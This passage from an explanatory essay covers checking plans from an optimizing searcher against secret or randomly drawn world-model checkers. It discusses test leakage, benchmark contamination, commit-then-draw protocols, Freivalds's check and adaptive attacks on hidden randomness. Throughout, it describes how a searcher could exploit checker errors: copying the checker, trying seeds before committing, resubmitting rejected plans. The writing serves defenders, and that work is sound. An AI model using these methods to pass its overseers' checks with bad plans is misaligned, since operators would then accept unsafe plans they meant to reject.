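| Hiding the type of defence helps | The defender has several reasonable options, and the attacker can't find out which one is in use |
| Publishing the checker makes it safer | People find and repair its errors before a searcher exploits them |

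The second assumption is the weakest, but an operator can test it by giving a separate team the data and tools that the searcher could plausibly get. The team builds a copy of the checker and uses it to look for bad plans that will pass the real one. If 12 of the team's 20 bad plans pass, the false acceptance rate to plan for is about 60%, even if the checker passes only 5% of bad plans from an honest search. The operator has to keep the team's plans and results from the real searcher, because they reveal the checker's weaknesses.

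The mathematician Claude Shannon restated Kerckhoffs's principle as "the enemy knows the system", which here means assuming that the team knows how the operator built the checker. If the false acceptance rate is still tolerable under that assumption, secrecy is a useful extra. Otherwise, the operator is depending on the searcher not to look for bad plans that the checker would accept.

### How secret tests leak and expire

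AI developers have a lot of experience with secret tests, because a benchmark loses much of its value once models have trained on its questions. Questions kept off the internet can still leak, because testing a commercial model normally requires sending them to the company's servers. The ARC Prize calls one of its two hidden puzzle sets "semi-private" for this reason.

The owner of a test may also have promised access to someone with an interest in the result. In January 2025, the research group Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, and had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and Epoch AI was withholding some problems from OpenAI. Outsiders had to trust OpenAI, whose models were being tested, not to misuse the problems it could see, though this doesn't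 show that it did.

A secret test can also stop being valid without anyone leaking it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test of whether AI agents can invent a training method as good as a recent human one they have never seen. The held-out method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Researchers had published it that January, so models trained later may have seen it.

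The agents could spend thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. Among models that didn't know the human method, GPT-5.6 Sol did best, achieving 15% of that method's gain, while Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the method. Their higher scores could reflect better research skills, a better memory of the published paper, or both, and the test can no longer separate these.

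The secret in this case lasted less than a year, even though nobody stole it. The method was public from the start, and the test worked only for models that hadn't yet learned about it. A held-out world model can stop being secret in the same way. Its recordings may appear in a public dataset, or the next version of the search model may start from a network pretrained on them. The operator may not notice, because the checker hasn't changed.

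It therefore makes sense to give a checker an expiry date instead of waiting for evidence of a leak. The operator can record where the checker's data came from, who has had access to it and when any of it became public, then compare those dates with how recent the search model's training data is. Keeping a replacement ready is expensive, but without one the operator will be under strong pressure to keep using an expired checker.

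Operators can also plant markers that help detect leaks. Some benchmark authors put a unique random string in their files, and a model that can complete the string has probably seen the files. With a world model, the operator could plant an error, for example by making the checker treat one drain cover as safe to cross at full speed. If a submitted route makes a detour to cross that drain cover at full speed, the operator should reject it and assume the checker has leaked. This won't detect a searcher that built its own copy from similar data, because that copy won't contain the planted error.

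## Keeping a random draw secret instead of a model

A random number makes a much better key than a world model, so an operator can base the check on a random draw. The operator publishes the method for generating checkers and scenarios, the searcher commits to a plan, and then the draw selects which checkers and scenarios to test it with. Nobody can steal or copy the secret before the draw, because it doesn't exist yet. This design fits Kerckhoffs's principle far better than a hidden model does.

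### Commit first, draw afterwards

1. Publish the generator. This is a program that turns a random number, called the seed, into a set of checkers and scenarios. For a delivery robot, it might choose the friction of the pavement, the weight of the parcel and how the pedestrians behave. The operator also publishes the pass mark, the number of checkers, the submission budget and the fallback.

2. Search. The searcher may read everything the operator has published and run the generator with seeds of its own.

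3. Commit. The searcher adds a long random string to the plan and publishes a cryptographic hash of the two together. The hash fixes the plan, because finding another plan with the same hash is practically impossible. It also hides the plan. Without the random string, a rival who suspected one of 10,000 routes could hash them all and see which one matched.

4. Draw the seed at a time announced in advance, from a source that neither side controls.

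5. Reveal. The searcher hands over the plan and the random string, and the operator confirms that they match the hash. Refusing to reveal counts as a rejection. Otherwise a searcher could commit to a hundred plans, look at the seed and reveal only one that passes.

6. Check. The operator runs the plan on the checkers that the seed produces. If it passes, the plan that matches the hash goes into use, and no other version. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) applies the same rule to matrix products, because a system could otherwise verify one product and then use a different one.

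7. Publish the seed and, if possible, the plan. Outsiders can then repeat the whole check, which a secret model doesn't allow. Training a neural network twice from the same seed may not give exactly the same network, so the operator should publish the finished checkers too.

Some competitions already work in this order. *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)* (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, 2026) sets out the rules of a contest between programs that decide whether logical formulas can be true. The library of formulas and the program that selects from it are both public. Each entrant submits a whole number along with its program. The organizers sum these numbers, add 100 times the opening value of a New York Stock Exchange index, and use the result as the seed for selecting the formulas. In 2025, SMT-COMP required final programs by 27 June and took the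 index value on 30 June, so nobody could know the seed when choosing a number.

A stock index is good enough for a contest but rather predictable for a plan check. Suppose the index usually opens within 100 points of its last close and is quoted in hundredths of a point. Someone who knows all the entrants' numbers could then narrow the seed to about 20,000 likely values. A searcher with enough computing time could try its plan on all of them before committing. A seed with 128 random bits would have too many possible values to try.

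### The chance that a bad plan gets through

Suppose a bad plan would pass a fraction f of the checkers in a large pool. If the operator draws r checkers independently and accepts the plan only if it passes all of them, the probability of accepting it is fʳ. A plan that would pass 30% of the pool has a 30% chance of being accepted with one checker and a 0.24% chance with five.

A thousand such plans would still have about a 91% chance of at least one acceptance, since 1 − (1 − 0.0024)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.91. With five checkers, an operator who tolerates a total risk of 1% can allow only four submissions. Ten checkers would reduce the risk from a thousand submissions to about 0.6%.

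Fresh draws also give a rejected plan another chance. Resubmitting it to a fixed checker is pointless unless the test itself is noisy. But if each attempt draws five new checkers, a plan that fools 30% of the pool has even odds of passing within 285 attempts. The operator should therefore refuse plans that have already failed and count near copies against the budget.

A penalty for failure can help too. In the contest that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe, a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one costs 150, so an entrant gains by answering only when it is more than about 94% sure. (The contest also makes entrants fix their tools' settings before the final test sets become public.)

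The 30% is optimistic if the searcher is trying to pass. It can run the published generator thousands of times and look for the plan that fools the largest share of the pool. The number of checkers needed rises steeply with that share:

| Share of the pool that the plan fools | Checkers needed to keep its chance of passing at or below 1% |
|---|---|
| 30% | 4 |
| 50% | 7 |
| 80% | 21 |
| 95% | 90 |
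| 99% | 459 |
| 100% | No number is enough |

Good plans also have to pass all five checkers. If each checker wrongly rejects 10% of good plans, independently of the others, a good plan passes them all only 59% of the time. Requiring at least four passes instead raises this to 92%, but it also raises the chance of accepting a bad plan from 0.24% to 3.1% if 30% of the pool would wrongly pass it.

An average value of f can be misleading. In each row of the next table, a checker passes 30% of bad plans on average, but the way the errors are spread differs from row to row.

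| How the errors are spread | Bad plans that pass 5 checkers | Bad plans that pass 20 checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Every bad plan fools 30% of the pool | 0.24% | Fewer than 1 in 10 billion |
| Half of them fool 60% of the pool, and the rest fool none | 3.9% | 0.002% |
| 30% of them fool the whole pool, and the rest fool none | 30% | 30% |

In the last row, the checkers all have the same error, so drawing more of them doesn't help. An operator who has measured only the average can't tell these cases apart. Doing so requires testing each bad plan on many checkers, and the bad plans that nearly all of them accept matter most.

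### Freivalds's check

In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds showed that a test of this kind works very well for checking a matrix product without recomputing it. Suppose an untrusted computer receives two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, A and B, and returns a matrix C that is supposed to equal AB. The checker then sets each of the 1,000 entries of a vector x to 0 or 1 by coin toss, and compares A(Bx) with Cx. This takes about 3 million multiplications, while computing AB in the ordinary way takes a billion.

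A correct product always passes, and a wrong one passes at most half the time. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. The check can pass only if row i of D multiplied by x gives zero. With the other entries of x fixed, changing entry j from 0 to 1 changes the result, so at most one of the two values gives zero. Twenty independent checks therefore miss a wrong product less than once in a million.

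The vector x has to be drawn after the computer returns its answer, C. If x were fixed in advance as all ones, the computer could add 1 to one entry of C and subtract 1 from another in the same row, and the check would still pass. Checksums fixed in advance have this weakness. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) points out that one widely known checksum scheme misses infinitely many patterns of error, even in 2×2 matrices.

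Keeping one vector secret and reusing it is sometimes worthwhile. In *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018), a protected part of a processor sends a neural network's large multiplications to a faster chip that it doesn't trust. With only one input at a time, checking a multiplication takes about as much computation as doing it. *Maverick* (2026), a system for outsourcing language-model computations, notes the same limit. *Slalom* gets around it by multiplying the network's fixed weights by the secret vector once and storing the result. If the vector stays secret, using it n times makes the chance of missing an error at most n times as large. With this design, the protected system checked its results and still ran 6 to 20 times as fast as it would have by doing all the work itself.

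Even Freivalds's check formally needs a limit on uses, but the limit can be too high to matter in practice. If the vector's entries come from p possible values and each product has to pass s checks, the chance of accepting at least one wrong product in Q uses is at most Q/pˢ. With the settings in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing*, the risk over a trillion uses would be below one in 10⁴².

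World models lack the property that makes this possible, a limit on f that holds for every wrong answer, however cleverly chosen. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) requires such a limit before a check can count as evidence about an AI system's claim, so another AI model can serve as the checker only if its chance of passing a false claim has a known limit for every strategy. Nobody can derive such a limit for a pool of learned world models, so the operator can only measure f for the worst plan anyone has found so far.

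A second difference is that Freivalds's vector mixes all the entries together, while a random scenario usually tests only a small part of a plan. The vector therefore catches even one wrong entry in a million at least half the time. In Zhang, Foster and Sedoc's example, an organizer checks one randomly chosen requirement of a conference schedule. If the schedule breaks one of its 100 requirements, a single check finds the problem 1% of the time. Finding it with 99% confidence takes 459 random checks, so checking all 100 requirements would be quicker. A delivery route that fails only on wet grass is more like the schedule than the matrix product.

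### Hidden randomness that wears out

Drawing a new vector for each check is easy, but many programs draw their random numbers once, keep them secret and use them for every query. Reusing them is safe only while the queries don't depend on earlier answers.

Woodruff and Zhou (2026) give a simple example in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*. A program needs to estimate the sum of the squares of a long list of numbers, but has too little memory to store the list. It gives each position a random plus or minus sign, adds up the signed numbers and squares the total. The estimate is right on average if the numbers don't depend on the signs. But if someone works out the signs and submits 1,000 entries of 1 or −1 that match them, the estimate is 1,000,000 and the true answer is 1,000. This kind of dependence can also build up without malice when an optimization program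 keeps reusing the same estimator.

The same thing can happen to a Bloom filter, a compact record of a set that always recognizes its members but also wrongly recognizes a small share ε of other items. *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments* (Naor and Yogev, 2014) describes a spam filter that stores its trusted addresses this way. A spammer can email their own account from different addresses, see which get through, and use the results to find many more that the filter wrongly trusts.

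For n addresses and an error rate of ε, the filter needs about n log₂(1/ε) bits if the queries don't depend on its answers. That is 6.6 million bits, or 830 kilobytes, for a million addresses and a 1% error rate. Naor and Yogev built a filter that withstands t adaptive queries from an attacker with unlimited computing power. It uses on the order of n log₂(1/ε) + t bits, so each extra query requires roughly one more bit. If the attacker has realistic computing power, scrambling every address with a secret key before looking it up is enough. The key might add only 128 bits, and the filter then withstands any number of queries such an attacker could make.

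That key is small and replaceable, as Kerckhoffs wanted, but a world model can't use one in the same way. Scrambling works because the spelling of an address doesn't reveal whether it is on the list. To be useful, a world model has to give similar predictions for similar plans, so one accepted exploit usually leads to others like it.

*A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* (Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that is easier to transfer. The program keeps several hidden copies of its random summary. It answers from one copy until the answer has to change noticeably, then retires that copy and moves to the next. A count that rises from one to a million grows by 10% only about 145 times, so about 145 copies are enough, however many updates arrive. Retiring a copy this way is similar to retiring a plan checker at its first acceptance, because repeating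 the same answer reveals little.

Better ways of answering queries can't protect a fixed hidden test indefinitely. Cohen and Stemmer (2026), in *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier*, studied summaries that estimate the length of a vector from k fixed, hidden measurements. Such a summary can handle exponentially many queries in k if the queries don't depend on its answers. When they do, splitting the measurements into fresh summaries, one for each query, allows roughly k queries, and adding noise to the answers raises this to roughly k². Cohen and Stemmer proved that no method can do much better. After about k² log k queries, their attack forces nearly half the answers in a batch to be wrong, even if the program answering them has unlimited computing power and was designed with full knowledge of the attack.

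The attack needs only yes-or-no answers. This is consistent with the millions of submissions that the Generic Holdout allows, because the Generic Holdout stops at the first acceptance, while Cohen and Stemmer's attacker keeps receiving both kinds of answer. Their theorem covers a particular kind of linear summary, so it can't be used to calculate how many submissions a world model can safely allow. But it is a good reason to replace the hidden test rather than rely on adding noise to its answers.

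### What to draw and what it costs

The cheapest things to draw are often the least informative.

| What the draw varies | Cost of another checker | Exploits that fool every checker |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios within one model | Almost nothing | Those that use any error in that model |
| Uncertain settings, such as friction | Almost nothing | Those that use an effect missing from every version |
| Training seeds, or parts of one dataset | One training run | Those that use an error in the dataset |
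| Separately built models | A new team and new data | Those that use a mistake all the teams made |
| Place, day and conditions of a real test | A real trial | None that depend on a modelling error |

In the first two rows, as in the method of Alamo and colleagues, the main resource used is computing time, which can add up. The 2025 SMT-COMP took almost ten years of processor time, spread over many machines, and Winterer and colleagues cut the number of test formulas for 2026.

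A random draw avoids having to run every checker in the pool, but it never catches a bad plan that would pass all of them. An operator with 20 separately built models that run quickly should use all 20, so that a plan that passes only 30% of them will fail. The operator should also keep those models secret, because a searcher who could run them could submit a plan that passes every one.

A small pool therefore has to stay secret, as do the models left after each draw. If each submission uses five of the 20 models and the operator then publishes or retires them, the pool lasts for four submissions. Building 20 models for four submissions is hard to justify unless a bad plan would do great damage. A published generator doesn't run out, but its models are much more likely to share errors.

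With real tests, the operator can prepare many conditions and run only a few. For example, a delivery company could list 200 streets and draw five for the trial after the route-planning program is final. The program has to be ready for all 200 streets, but the company pays for only five trials. A program that works on only 80% of the streets will still pass all five trials about a third of the time.

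### Who makes the draw

An operator who makes the draw alone can cheat by repeating it. A favoured plan with a 0.24% chance of passing each draw would have an even chance of passing at least once in 285 secret draws. The operator could also tell a friendly searcher the seed before it commits. A published log of commitments, with a fixed time for each draw, makes both kinds of cheating easier to detect.

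The two sides can also make the draw together. Each picks a random number and publishes a hash of it. After the plan is committed, both reveal their numbers, and the sum, reduced to a fixed range, becomes the seed. If either number is truly random and independent of the other, the seed is random too. Whoever reveals second can see the result and refuse to continue, so the two sides have to agree in advance on what happens then. For example, they could agree that a searcher who refuses has failed and that an operator who refuses must hand the draw to an outsider.

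Public randomness beacons, which some organizations run to publish a new random number at regular intervals, avoid this problem. Before the searcher commits, the operator only has to name the beacon and the time of the number that will be used. This requires trusting whoever runs the beacon, but numbers from several beacons can be combined in the same way as the two sides' numbers.

In all these arrangements, the seed has to stay unknown only until the commitment. If it leaks before then, the operator can easily replace it by canceling the draw and making another.

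### Choosing between a secret model and a public draw

A secret model is better when the operator has only one good source of independent evidence, such as recordings from a site the searcher has never seen. Splitting those recordings among a pool of checkers would produce weaker checkers with the same errors, and publishing the checkers would let the searcher look for those errors. Secrecy is also easier to maintain on a short project with an honest searcher and one or two submissions.

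A public draw suits a system that will judge many plans over several years, particularly if outsiders need to verify the results or the searcher has a reason to predict them. It works only if the pool's members fail on different plans.

An operator who can estimate how many bad plans pass can compare the two directly. A secret model that lets through 5% of bad plans is about as strict as 14 randomly drawn checkers when each bad plan passes 80% of the checkers in the pool. If each bad plan passes 30% of the pool, three drawn checkers are stricter than the secret model. If bad plans pass the whole pool, only the secret model can reject them.

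Using both a random draw and a secret model is often best. The operator puts every plan through the public draw and sends only those that pass to the secret model or a real test. Out of 100 bad plans that would each pass 80% of the checkers in the pool, about 33 would pass five drawn checkers, so the secret model would judge about a third as many plans. The searcher can rerun the public stage, so it will know when the secret model rejected its plan. Those rejections have to count against the secret model's own budget.
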